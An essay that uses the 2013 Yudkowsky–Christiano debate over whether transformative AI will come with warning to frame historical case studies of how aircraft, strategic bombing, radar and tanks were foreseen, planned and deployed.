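# Which powerful technologies were foreseen, and which arrived without warning

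## The claim that big technological impacts come with warning

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which inventions will matter, when, and how much. In its strong form, the claim that big technological impacts come with warning is that people predicted and planned for every technology with a large economic or military effect, years before the effect came. This view of the record is more flattering and less familiar than the one in popular histories, which dwell on embarrassments such as the expert who dismissed a machine shortly before it worked.

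The question matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers expect transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and some of them expect it to arrive with little notice. If big technological impacts have always come with warning, a sudden transformation that nobody had planned for would be unprecedented, and predicting one would require an unusually good argument. The prediction is much less odd if even a few big impacts came without warning.

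### The exchange of June 2013

The strong form comes from *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 13 June 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, criticised predictions that everyone will understand what some striking event means and then rally to the right policy. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, for example, expected the rejuvenation of an elderly mouse to set off public demand for a huge research programme on human ageing. Yudkowsky expected about a week of media fuss. He thought outsiders would likewise see each advance in AI as one more press release about a computer that had won at chess or a television quiz.

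Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, objected in the comments under the post. As far as he knew, "people have predicted every single big economic impact from technology well in advance", and he meant that they had made appropriate plans as well as remarks. He asked for counterexamples. He had in mind only a few years of warning. He argued that when solving a problem would make money, many people work on it and many more follow their progress. Such problems usually have many parts that take a long time to get right, and a partial solution is already useful, so people build intermediate versions. He accepted that a new proof in mathematics can surprise everyone, but he knew of no such surprise that had gone on to have even a modest effect on the economy.

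Yudkowsky offered the atomic bomb as a counterexample, and questioned whether it should be discounted because commercial nuclear power plants came another thirteen years later. He saw no obvious reason to compare AI with the power plant rather than the bomb. He granted that firms with a stake in useful AI tools might well anticipate their economic effects. But anticipating those effects would not mean foreseeing a catastrophe, which in his case was an AI that improves itself very rapidly, let alone adopting wise policies to deal with it.

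Christiano conceded that the bomb was a good example for Yudkowsky's side, though an unusually extreme one. He questioned whether the first bombs were much more destructive than conventional bombing already was. He also thought that people who knew the field had understood the prospect for years, and that wartime secrecy made the bomb a special case. The public learned of the weapon only after it had destroyed a city.

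Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed less about AI than the strong claim suggests. Christiano put the chance that AI would develop surprisingly quickly at about 10%, and thought that people took this possibility much too lightly. But he objected to near-certainty about an unprecedented event. The two later continued the disagreement in a debate over takeoff, the period in which AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming.

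Among other readers, one listed "big jumpy events", including nuclear chain reactions, Sputnik, penicillin and the Wright brothers, and contrasted them with the gradual spread of the internet, solar power and better crop yields. A second suspected that the list was biased towards events that made the news, and said an invention such as the forked needle for smallpox vaccination may have mattered a great deal without making the news. A third argued that even a weak demonstration can persuade people. He wrote that the tanks at the Battle of Cambrai in 1917 were slow and kept breaking down, but governments still built their later doctrine around tanks. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's post, but it does little to support Christiano's claim about what people expected beforehand, because it concerns how fast they come to believe in a device that already works.

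### Grades of warning

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked Christiano in the same thread whether "people" meant at least one person, a few, most people, or most elites. Christiano replied that he meant a smart person who knew something about the area. He thought that if you had told such a person the technology would soon have a huge economic impact, they would have found this plausible and had a reasonable idea of how large it would be.

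This standard is usable but weaker than the first statement, in which people had made plans, because someone can find a stranger's idea plausible without ever having thought of it before. "Foreseen" can mean anything from a line in a novel to an item in a government budget, so two people who agree on every historical fact can still disagree about whether a technology was a surprise. A scale with four grades removes some of this ambiguity. To see how it works, suppose that engineers develop a machine that bores tunnels by melting the rock.

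| Grade of warning | What earns it | The rock melter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined | Fiction or speculation | 1868: a novelist sends an army under a mountain range through a melted tunnel |
| Argued | A mechanism drawn from known science or working models | 1884: a physicist works out the heat required and shows that an electric arc could supply it |
| Planned | Money, an institution or a law | 1891: a railway company pays for a workshop and six engineers |
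| Dated | A forecast roughly right about time and size | 1908: a government engineer predicts that melted tunnels will cut freight costs by a tenth within about ten years |

Two further dates matter, those of the first working version and of major impact. The first working version is the first device that does the job at all, however badly. Suppose the railway's engineers build theirs in 1897, and it advances only one metre a day. Major impact is a measurable effect on national output, living standards or how wars are fought. The definition includes military effects because of Yudkowsky's reply that counting only economic effects would include nuclear power plants but leave out nuclear bombs. The melter has its major impact in 1919, when cheaper freight on new lines through the mountains measurably raises national output.

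An important invention does not necessarily have a major impact. AI Impacts is a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. Its *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* covers inventions that brought important new capabilities or marked clear turning points in how civilisation solves problems, such as flight, the telegraph, the laser and the transistor. A machine can provide a new capability on the day it first works and still take decades to affect any national statistic.

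The warning interval is the time from the first serious plan to the major impact, here 28 years (1891 to 1919). The rollout interval is the time from the first working version to the major impact, here 22 years. Both figures are incomplete without a record of who was warned, which may be the inventors, other experts, governments or the public. The railway's engineers had 28 years of warning, while the government had eleven if it first took notice with the forecast of 1908. Newspaper readers who thought the project was a joke until the first train came through had no warning.

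Another measure, discontinuity, concerns the speed of progress, regardless of what anyone expected. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Suppose the speed of the best ordinary drills had been rising by one metre a day every five years and had reached ten metres a day in 1912, when a redesigned melter managed sixteen. The extra six metres a day amount to thirty years of progress. The machine of 1897 caused no jump, because the drills were much faster.

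Thirty years would be a large jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare. AI Impacts doesn't count a measure's first rise from zero, because otherwise every new product would qualify as a jump. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from none to one on the first day of production.

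Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a real discontinuity. According to AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, the power of explosives relative to their weight had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and then doubled more than eleven times when the first nuclear weapons appeared. At the old rate, that is over 6,000 years of progress. Physicists had argued beforehand that such weapons were possible, so even an enormous discontinuity can come with warning. Smooth progress can also surprise people if nobody outside the field is watching the trend. Evidence that progress is usually gradual therefore supports Christiano's claim only indirectly. In a later post, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the view of progress as continuous makes no strong prediction about this case.

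### Expecting, dating and preparing

The claim combines three questions that can have different answers: whether people expected the technology, whether they expected it at the time it arrived, and whether they did anything about it.

The Soviet atomic bomb shows the difference between the first two. American officials knew that the Soviet Union would get one eventually. According to work on technological surprise by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, the test came in August 1949, five years earlier than the US had estimated. On the foresight scale, the bomb was well past "planned" but did not reach "dated". Five years is a small error for a long-range forecast, but it is longer than the "few years" Christiano claimed.

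People can also expect a device without expecting its effect. Firms built the consumer quadcopter for aerial photography, and soldiers in Ukraine now use it for reconnaissance and to drop small munitions. The Hoover Institution counts this as a strategic surprise, which it defines as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and demands a major response. By that definition, a product already on sale to the public can still surprise military planners. The institution gives a similar account of R1, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which shocked policy circles in Washington in January 2025 although Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had made it visible for months.

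The 2013 dispute was mostly about preparation. Shortly before Yudkowsky's post, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, set out an argument for hope in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. The argument was that visible signals will probably precede AI, and that if they do, elites will probably take safety measures, as they did over the risk of asteroid impacts. Muehlhauser took little comfort from this. He put the chance of AI without visible signals above 10%, and he thought that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning, as with climate change and the financial crisis of 2008.

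A year later, his *Will AGI surprise the world?* (2014) forecast that policy-makers and industry leaders would generally know AGI was coming, but would still be unable to fund the necessary work or coordinate well enough to do it. If he is right, Christiano is right about the history, but Yudkowsky still has reason for pessimism. Christiano saw a closer link between warning and outcome. He expected that elites who saw AI coming would make good-faith attempts to limit the harm, and that this would make a real difference. Wei Dai thought that a few years to a decade was too little time for things to turn out well by default. Showing that someone foresaw a technology does not settle this disagreement, which is about whether people would prepare well enough.

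### What would count as a counterexample

Christiano asked for counterexamples, so it is fair to define one in advance, mostly by his own standard. Taking "a few years" to mean three, a technology refutes the claim if it had a major impact and if, three years earlier, well-informed people outside the inventing team would have called an impact of that size implausible. The best evidence is plans and funding at that date, followed closely by the published opinions of people in the field. When a technology is developed in secret, insiders may have years of warning while colleagues in another country have none. Such a case should count for the claim among insiders and against it among those who didn't know.

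The claim becomes impossible to refute if one relaxes any part of this far enough. Novelists have imagined nearly everything, including many things that never came, so a standard that accepts fiction will count nearly any invention as foreseen. Accepting the inventors' own private plans as warning is hardly better, because then only an accidental discovery could be a surprise. Ord (2022) lists political support, strategic resources and a vast amount of mundane work among the requirements for the atomic bomb, alongside the scientific breakthroughs, and nobody does all that without a plan. One can also date the impact late enough to make the warning look long, as Yudkowsky suspected in the case of the power plants, or search measures of performance until one turns up that rose smoothly.

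In hindsight, it is also easy to find quotations that make a technology look either foreseen or unforeseen. In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. A writer could quote Hofstadter to show that this was a surprise, or quote the engineers who had spent decades building stronger programs to show that it was expected. The test has to rest on what informed people generally thought, and budgets are harder to cherry-pick as evidence of that than quotations are.

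An overly strict standard would be just as useless. If warning requires that the public knew the date and size of the impact in advance, almost every technology in history counts as a surprise, and we would learn little about AI from the claim's failure.

A commenter on *Will AGI surprise the world?* stated a narrower version of the claim that is easier to test. He argued that the first algorithm for a given task will not be very important economically, because otherwise someone would have written it sooner. If the same is true of technology in general, the rollout interval should never be close to zero, because the first working version should always be too poor, expensive or limited to matter much. A single device that changed a war or an economy within months of first working would refute this, even if people had predicted it.

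## Aircraft

The aeroplane came after unusually long warning, though it is also the subject of many of the best-known quotations about failed prediction. Engineers and scientists had been publishing on heavier-than-air flight for almost a century when Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered machine in December 1903.

### The warning before 1903

People have imagined flight for as long as they have told stories, so the lowest grade on the foresight scale means little here. Aircraft reached the next grade, "argued", in 1809 and 1810, when George Cayley, an English landowner, published *On Aerial Navigation*. Most earlier designers had copied birds, whose wings hold them up and drive them forward in the same stroke. Cayley proposed separating these functions, with a fixed wing, tilted slightly upwards against the oncoming air, to supply lift and an engine to supply thrust. The thrust would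 only have to overcome air resistance. Aeroplanes still work this way. Cayley measured lift by swinging model surfaces round on the end of an arm and later built full-size gliders, but the steam engines of his day were too heavy to fly.

By the 1890s others were getting close. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. That same year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. In an essay reprinted by Library of America (2013), Langley claimed to have shown that mechanical flight was practicable. He left its commercial development to others and wrote that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened".

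The US War Department gave Langley $50,000 in 1898, during the war with Spain, to build a machine that could carry a man. This puts the aeroplane at "planned" five years before it flew. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit because balloon crews could not yet aim what they dropped, but a better machine might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle and shorten the war. The delegates had no particular machine in mind, so the declaration is better evidence that they expected bombing than that they expected aeroplanes.

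In *Anticipations* (1901), H. G. Wells predicted that a successful aeroplane would have flown and come home safely long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950", and that armies would then use it at once. He was right about its military use, but he wrongly thought it improbable that flying would ever seriously change transport. His date of 1950 was correct as an outer limit, but a government could hardly have used it to decide when to start preparing.

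### Getting the date wrong

Wilbur Wright did no better, although he knew more about flight than almost anyone alive. In the summer of 1901, the brothers' second glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. In his own account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur said that they considered the experiments a failure and that he predicted "that men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". The more famous figure comes from a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908. According to Aviation Quotations, he confessed there that he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years, and said that the shock of being wrong had kept him from predicting anything since. Orville remembered the remark as "not within a thousand years". All three versions are later recollections of something Wilbur said at a low point,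 so the exact number is unreliable, but his pessimism two years before the first flight was real.

The most prominent sceptic was Simon Newcomb, an astronomer with a worldwide reputation. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he argued that the answer depended on scientific discoveries nobody had yet made. He predicted that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Down to Earth*, 2009).

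Newcomb argued that the weight of a machine grows with the cube of its length, while its wing area grows only with the square, according to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*. If you double every dimension, the wings have four times the area but must hold up eight times the weight, so a design that works as a toy should fail at the size of a man. The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can make up the difference by flying about 1.4 times as fast. Engineers also don't have to enlarge every part in proportion, because they can build a big wing from cloth, wire and thin struts.

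Newcomb's other objection was weaker. In October 1903, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how the pilot could stop, since speed alone held him up and a machine that slowed down would fall "a dead mass". Lilienthal had already landed gliders many hundreds of times by raising the front and losing speed just above the ground. Newcomb was a first-rate scientist, but he came from a neighbouring field and had not absorbed what people working on flight already knew.

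The newspapers were harsher. On Christmas Eve 1897, according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, *The Washington Post* declared, "It is a fact that man can't fly." On 7 October 1903, a catapult launched Langley's full-size machine from a houseboat on the Potomac, and it dropped straight into the river. Two days later *The New York Times* printed the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which is notorious for its estimate that a working machine might take one to ten million years. The figure came from a comparison with evolution. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in a million or more. The editorial reads as mockery of Langley and is a poor guide to what informed people believed. Langley's machine crashed again on 8 December, nine days before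 the Wrights flew, and the War Department withdrew its support.

### What the Wrights solved

Langley's machine had a far more powerful engine than the Wrights', so engine power does not explain why he failed and they succeeded. The brothers began with control. Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by swinging his body, but according to American Heritage, this could not bring a glider back once a gust had tipped it past a certain angle. The Wrights instead twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other and rolled the machine level. By 1902 they had added a movable rudder to the wing-twisting and the forward elevator, and could control all three axes of motion (roll, yaw and pitch).

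They also corrected the data. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C

where L is lift in pounds, S is wing area in square feet, V is airspeed in miles per hour, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. The accepted value of k, named after the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton, was 0.005. The Wrights found that it should be about 0.0033, which meant that every calculation had overstated lift by half. In the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan, tested as many as 200 model wings in it, and drew up their own tables for C. Their glider of 1902 performed much as the new numbers predicted.

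The Wright brothers' last big problem was the propeller. They had hoped to borrow a theory from shipbuilders but found nothing they could use. They worked out that a propeller is a wing moving in a circle, used their wind-tunnel tables to design a pair, and carved propellers that turned roughly three quarters of the engine's power into thrust.

All of this made a weak engine good enough. A French account of the Wrights' work, translated in Early French Flight (2017), held that a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms per horsepower, and that motors designed fifty years earlier would have been adequate. It disputed the common view that a lack of light motors had held back flight in the nineteenth century. This may overstate the case, but it helps explain why forecasters did so badly. Anyone could follow the steady improvement of engines, but the missing knowledge was about balance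 and air pressure, where outsiders had no trend to extrapolate.

The Flyer could do very little. *The Beginning of Human Flight* reports that it made four flights on 17 December 1903, the first lasting 12 seconds and the last covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then wrecked it. Ferdinand Ferber, a French officer who was building his own gliders, was relieved by the news. *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* quotes Ferber's letter, which said that the experiment was "not as grand as we thought", though still a new fact, and that the winter break gave French experimenters "a respite of six months".

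### From 1903 to the airlines

By October 1905 the Wrights had a practical aeroplane. Their third Flyer could bank, turn, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage. Most of the world did not know or did not believe it. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe*, rejects the later excuse that the brothers had hidden their experiments, and argues that journalists could not bring themselves to accept that men had flown. The War Department was doubtful because it had already lost money on Langley's failed machine. The board that had funded Langley turned down the Wrights' offers in 1905 and asked to see a working machine first.

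The Wright brothers did not fly between October 1905 and the spring of 1908. Doubt about them ended in August 1908, when Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans. In a letter quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*, Wilbur told Orville that people who had doubted the brothers could do anything were now "ready to believe that we can do everything".

Governments had begun to act shortly before this. The US Army's Signal Corps invited bids at the end of 1907, and the Wrights planned to ask $25,000, half of what Langley had received, for a machine that could fly at 40 miles an hour. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute (1908) thought the terms unreasonable because a bidder would forfeit a large bond if the machine failed to do "what nobody not even you has yet accomplished". The army signed a contract in 1908 and accepted its first aeroplane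 in 1909.

Wilbur Wright's forecasts from these years were uneven. In 1906 he assured Chanute that nobody else would develop a practical flyer within five years, but Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909. Wright (1908), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, predicted more accurately that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. Spending did grow in that time, though his figure was far too low.

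On 1 November 1911 an Italian lieutenant, Giulio Gavotti, dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, throwing four small ones by hand at Ottoman positions in Libya. They did little harm. In August 1914 the British army took about 60 aeroplanes to France. The following month Allied airmen saw the German First Army turning to pass east of Paris, and their reports helped commanders plan the counter-attack on the Marne. By the end of the war the Royal Air Force had about 22,000 aircraft, including trainers and reserves, and artillery on both sides depended on observers in the air to find targets.

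The Wright brothers expected aircraft to have military uses, but they did not foresee air combat on this scale. In a 1923 radio message quoted by Today in Science History, Orville said that "the wildest stretch of the imagination" at the time of the first flight could not have produced thousands of machines in deadly combat within fifteen years. The brothers had thought aircraft would prevent wars. Orville explained why in a wartime letter reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. If both sides could see everything, he reasoned, no government could hope to win by surprise, and none would start a war that it could win only by exhausting its enemy. Aircraft did expose troop movements, but governments went to war anyway.

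Air travel took much longer. Bowen and Rodrigue date the first scheduled flight with a paying passenger to 1 January 1914, across the bay between Tampa and St Petersburg in Florida. The war left surplus aircraft and thousands of unemployed pilots, but for years American airlines depended on government contracts to carry mail. That changed with the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936. The president of American Airlines called it the first aeroplane that could make money just by carrying passengers.

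### Smooth speed and a jump across the Atlantic

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976 and finds only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 miles an hour, which Flight's *Speed Record* (1956) reported as 310 miles an hour above the old record. Records had been rising by an average of 16 miles an hour each year, so the gain equalled about 19 years of progress. From then until 1965 they rose by 129 miles an hour each year. Even the 1956 jump followed a plan, because the British government had ordered the aircraft specifically to study supersonic flight.

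The record speed for crossing the Atlantic, by contrast, jumped sharply in June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots. Steamships had set every earlier record since 1841, and AI Impacts estimates that the flight equalled 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Four later aircraft each added a jump of 19 to 25 years. AI Impacts has not verified the underlying records for either measure, but missing data could hardly explain a jump as large as the one in 1919.

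The two results are compatible because aeroplanes were already fast before 1919. In 1913, a French racing aircraft beat the average speed of Alcock and Brown's 1919 flight. The improvement since then was in range. Once an aeroplane could carry enough fuel for the whole crossing, the record went from the speed of ships to the speed of aircraft in a day. A capability can therefore improve gradually and still produce a sudden jump in something people care about when it becomes sufficient for a new task.

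This jump surprised nobody in aviation. In 1913 the *Daily Mail* had offered £10,000 for a non-stop crossing, and several teams were waiting in Newfoundland for good weather. The jump had little immediate effect on travel. The number of passengers crossing by air did not reach 312,000 until 1950, according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*.

### Forecasts of bombing

After 1908, forecasters typically expected too much of aircraft rather than too little. In Wells's novel *The War in the Air* (1908), a German airship fleet destroys much of New York, and the world war that follows brings down civilisation through financial panic, famine and disease. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, turned a similar vision into doctrine in *The Command of the Air* (1921), arguing that no defence could stop aircraft because they could approach from any direction, and that dropping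 explosives, fire and poison gas on cities would quickly break a population's will. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and a leading member of the British government, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

British officials tried to estimate how many casualties bombing would cause. German raids in the First World War had killed or injured about 16 people per ton of bombs. A few daylight raids on London in 1917 had caused far more casualties per ton, and planners settled on a figure of 50. In 1937 they estimated that a sixty-day German attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, that implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

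German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians during the Second World War, a tenth of the number forecast for two months. The planners overestimated the tonnage of a sudden opening attack, but their larger error was in how many people each ton would kill. They expected about 17 deaths a ton, and the actual figure was close to one. They had extrapolated from a few raids that caught people in the open or in crowded buildings without shelters. Germany did not drop gas on British cities, and morale held.

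The forecasts still influenced policy. The government issued some 38 million gas masks, evacuated about 1.5 million people from the cities in September 1939, and negotiated over Czechoslovakia in 1938 fearing a knockout blow.

Radar undermined an assumption behind Baldwin's speech. Without early warning, bombers could reach a city before fighters had time to take off and climb, and no air force could keep enough fighters in the air all day. In early 1935 the Air Ministry asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. On 26 February 1935 they used a BBC transmitter to detect a bomber about eight miles away. Later sets sent out short pulses and timed the echoes. A radio wave travels about 186,000 miles a second,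 so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an aircraft about 93 miles away.

By the outbreak of war about twenty radar stations covered the southern and eastern coasts of Britain, and in the summer of 1940 they let controllers send fighters towards incoming raids instead of keeping them on patrol. The new fighters were also much faster than the bombers. Germany lost so many aircraft by day that it switched to bombing at night, when British fighters could seldom find their targets. The bombers then got through for eight months, but they caused nothing like the predicted collapse. Radar therefore disproved Baldwin's claim about defence, but the low death toll had more to do with the estimate of casualties per ton being too high.

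Douhet's supporters could point to later Allied bombing, which killed several hundred thousand German civilians and, in a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945, perhaps 100,000 people. But these attacks came after years of war and required enormous fleets, whereas the forecasters had expected ruin within weeks.

### Scoring the case

The dates below mark the aeroplane's major impact on war and on travel separately. The date for travel is on the early side, because airlines that could cover their costs were still a small part of national output in 1936.

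| | War | Air travel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First serious plan | 1898 | 1898 |
| First working version | 1903 | 1903 |
| Major impact | 1914 | About 1936 |
| Warning interval | 16 years | 38 years |
| Rollout interval | 11 years | 33 years |

The aeroplane clearly supports the claim under Christiano's test. In 1911, three years before the war, several armies owned aeroplanes and one had used them in combat, so an informed outsider would have found an important military role plausible. The commenter's narrower claim also holds, since the 1903 Flyer had no practical use. The first flight itself would fail the test for many educated people, including Newcomb, but it had no major impact.

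The highest grade, "dated", is harder to give. Wells gave a latest date that was too far off to be useful. Langley's "soon" was about right for flight but decades too early for a highway overhead. Wilbur made his most successful forecast only after he had a working machine. The bombing forecasts were right about the weapon but badly wrong about its effects, even though the forecasters had data from a recent war.

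Radar is harder to classify. It went from a first experiment to a decisive role in a major battle in about five years, mostly in secret. British insiders planned for it throughout, but in 1937 an informed person who didn't know about it had good reason to agree with Baldwin.

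## Tanks

A tank is an armed and armoured vehicle that runs on tracks, so it can cross ground that would stop a car. The first tanks fought on 15 September 1916. Inventors had described such machines thirteen years earlier, but no government paid to build one until early 1915.

### Designs that no army wanted

The best-known forecast is Wells's (1903) short story *The Land Ironclads*, in which an invasion has stalled for a month in front of the defenders' trenches. Fourteen armoured machines, each 80 to 100 feet long, then attack before dawn. They crawl over the trenches while riflemen inside shoot the defenders through portholes, and they rout the defending army within two hours. The defenders' guns disable only one machine. Infantry on bicycles follows to collect prisoners.

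Wells gave his machines twelve inches of iron armour, whereas the tanks of 1916 had at most about half an inch of steel. But his machines move on an existing invention, the pedrail, a wheel with flat feet hung around its rim, which the engineer Bramah Diplock had devised in 1899. Because Wells relied on a real mechanism, the story comes close to "argued" on the foresight scale.

He wavered in this view. Keller and Miller show in *Commanding the Land Ironclads* that in 1901 he could picture only shells smashing the wheels and hidden men rushing the crews. In 1927 he wrote that a tank attack was as out of date as a cavalry charge had been in 1913.

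Wells wrote for magazine readers, but three other men took designs to governments. Léon Levavasseur, a French artillery captain, sent his to the War Ministry in 1903. He proposed a 75 mm gun in a steel box on tracks, with an 80-horsepower petrol engine. His proposal clearly counts as "argued". The artillery's experts rejected it, reportedly because horses could already move guns well enough. In 1911 Gunther Burstyn, an Austro-Hungarian officer, designed a tracked vehicle with a revolving turret. The ministry in Vienna would not pay for a prototype and left him to find a manufacturer, and the German army showed no interest either.

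Lancelot de Mole, an Australian engineer, sent plans for a tracked vehicle to the War Office in London in 1912 and tried again during the war. Officials mishandled the correspondence, and the plans never reached the people who were building tanks. In 1919 a royal commission on awards to inventors praised his design and regretted that the War Office had overlooked it. The commission also accepted that the army did not yet have a use for such a machine in 1912.

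The armies knew about the idea but refused it, mostly because of its cost and because they saw no problem it would solve.

### Tractors and trenches

The parts needed to build a tank were available by 1914. The American firm Holt was already selling farmers tractors with tracks, which spread a vehicle's weight so that it doesn't sink into soft ground as it would on wheels. Petrol engines were light enough to fit inside a vehicle, and steelmakers could make plate that stopped rifle bullets without being too heavy to carry.

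Armoured cars already combined an engine with armour plate. *The Development and Use of Armoured Vehicles in the First World War* (Hill, 2020) describes a British "war car" that its designer exhibited in London in April 1902, and the armoured cars that Italy used in Libya in 1912. But these cars needed roads or firm ground, and the British army did not experiment with armoured fighting vehicles before the war. In July 1914 the Army Council sent a 77-word letter rejecting a proposal for self-propelled guns.

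Trench warfare created the demand for tanks within a few months. Barbed wire held attacking infantry in the open while machine guns fired on them. Artillery could cut the wire, but a long bombardment showed the enemy where the attack would come and churned up the ground the infantry had to cross. In a January 1915 letter to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, then minister in charge of the navy, reduced the problem to crossing 100 or 200 yards of open ground and wire.

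France and Russia were also looking for an answer. In January 1915 the French arms firm Schneider began studying Holt's tractors, and that December one of them crossed trenches on an old battlefield at Souain. Russian engineers built a machine of about 60 tonnes with enormous wheels, which failed its tests in 1915. The three countries had begun work within months of each other, after a decade in which none had wanted the idea. This suggests that the tank arrived when it did because of the trenches and owed little to any one inventor's insight.

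### From Swinton's proposal to Mother

J. F. C. Fuller, the chief staff officer of the Tank Corps for most of 1917 and 1918, wrote the fullest early account of the British programme, *Tanks in the Great War* (1920). He was a partisan who admitted that his history was deliberately uncritical, but he printed many of the documents. According to Fuller, in October 1914 Ernest Swinton, an army engineer, proposed an armoured vehicle based on the Holt tractor. Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, took up the idea, and Churchill endorsed Hankey's remarks in his letter. Churchill wanted forty or fifty armoured tractors built in secret, and argued that if they failed, the country would have wasted only a fairly small sum.

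The army tested two tractors early in 1915. Both trials failed, and officials concluded that the engineering difficulties might be impossible to overcome. The navy continued, and in February Churchill set up the Landship Committee under Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, the navy's chief designer of warships. One early suggestion was a three-wheeled vehicle with two wheels 40 feet across and an estimated weight of 300 tons. D'Eyncourt thought it would exceed 1,000 tons and persuaded Churchill to try something smaller. On 26 March 1915 Churchill approved an order for six wheeled machines and twelve on Diplock's pedrails, the device Wells had borrowed. The tank therefore counts as "planned" from just under eighteen months before its first battle.

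Neither type reached the front. Churchill left the navy in May and the pedrail order lapsed, although the builders already had the engines. The committee kept working on designs with William Tritton, the manager of an engineering firm in Lincoln, and Walter Wilson, who had designed an armoured car before the war. In June Swinton sent army headquarters in France a specification for a "machine-gun destroyer" that could climb a five-foot bank and cross a five-foot trench. The commander-in-chief, Sir John French, supported it, and the army and navy formed a joint committee.

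Tritton's first machine, Little Willie, was running by September 1915. It was essentially an armoured box on tractor tracks. Swinton reported that it could cross a gap of four and a half feet and turn "like a dog with a flea in its tail", but the joint committee now wanted one that could cross eight feet. For the next machine, known as Big Willie or Mother, Wilson ran the tracks right round a tall, lozenge-shaped hull. This shape let the front climb a bank, and the curved underside met the ground like part of a huge wheel, without a real wheel's weight. The guns went in boxes on the sides because a turret would have made the machine top-heavy.

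Mother ran in January 1916, and ministers and generals watched a demonstration on 2 February. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, is supposed to have dismissed the machine as a mechanical toy. But the army's chief of staff later claimed that Kitchener immediately agreed to order a hundred, and Hill suggests that Kitchener played it down to keep its value secret. By March a tank unit under Swinton's command had its headquarters at Bisley, according to the Western Front Association's *Organisation and Administration of The Tank Corps* (2008).

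Even on the British side, few people knew about the tank. On Christmas Day 1915, Douglas Haig, the new commander-in-chief in France, read a paper by Churchill that mentioned "caterpillars", and he had to send an officer to England to find out what they were.

Historians disagree about whether Britain could have moved faster. The royal commission credited the tank mainly to Churchill's "receptivity, courage and driving force" (quoted in Fletcher, 2007, *Churchill and the Tank (1)*). Hill argues that Churchill's committee was badly managed, which slowed the design and gave the engineers a specification that didn't suit the army. He also thinks Britain wasted the twelve years after 1902. If he is right, the government was partly responsible for the short warning.

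### The Somme, Cambrai and Amiens

| Battle | Tanks | How many lasted | Furthest advance on the first day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somme, 15 September 1916 | 49 available | 32 reached the start line | Over a mile |
| Cambrai, 20 November 1917 | 476, of which 378 were fighting tanks | 179 out of action by nightfall | About four miles |
| Amiens, 8 August 1918 | About 414 fighting tanks | 145 fit for action the next day | About eight miles |

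Accounts differ slightly on these figures, but all agree that most of the tanks on the Somme broke down or got stuck before they reached the German trenches. Hill considers many of the breakdowns predictable, because training had already worn the machines past their design life. The army also spread the tanks along the front in small groups, although *Notes on Tactics for Tanks*, written in June 1916, had urged that the whole unit fight in one zone. Haig was still impressed. Within hours he asked for five times as many tanks, and four days later his staff ordered 1,000.

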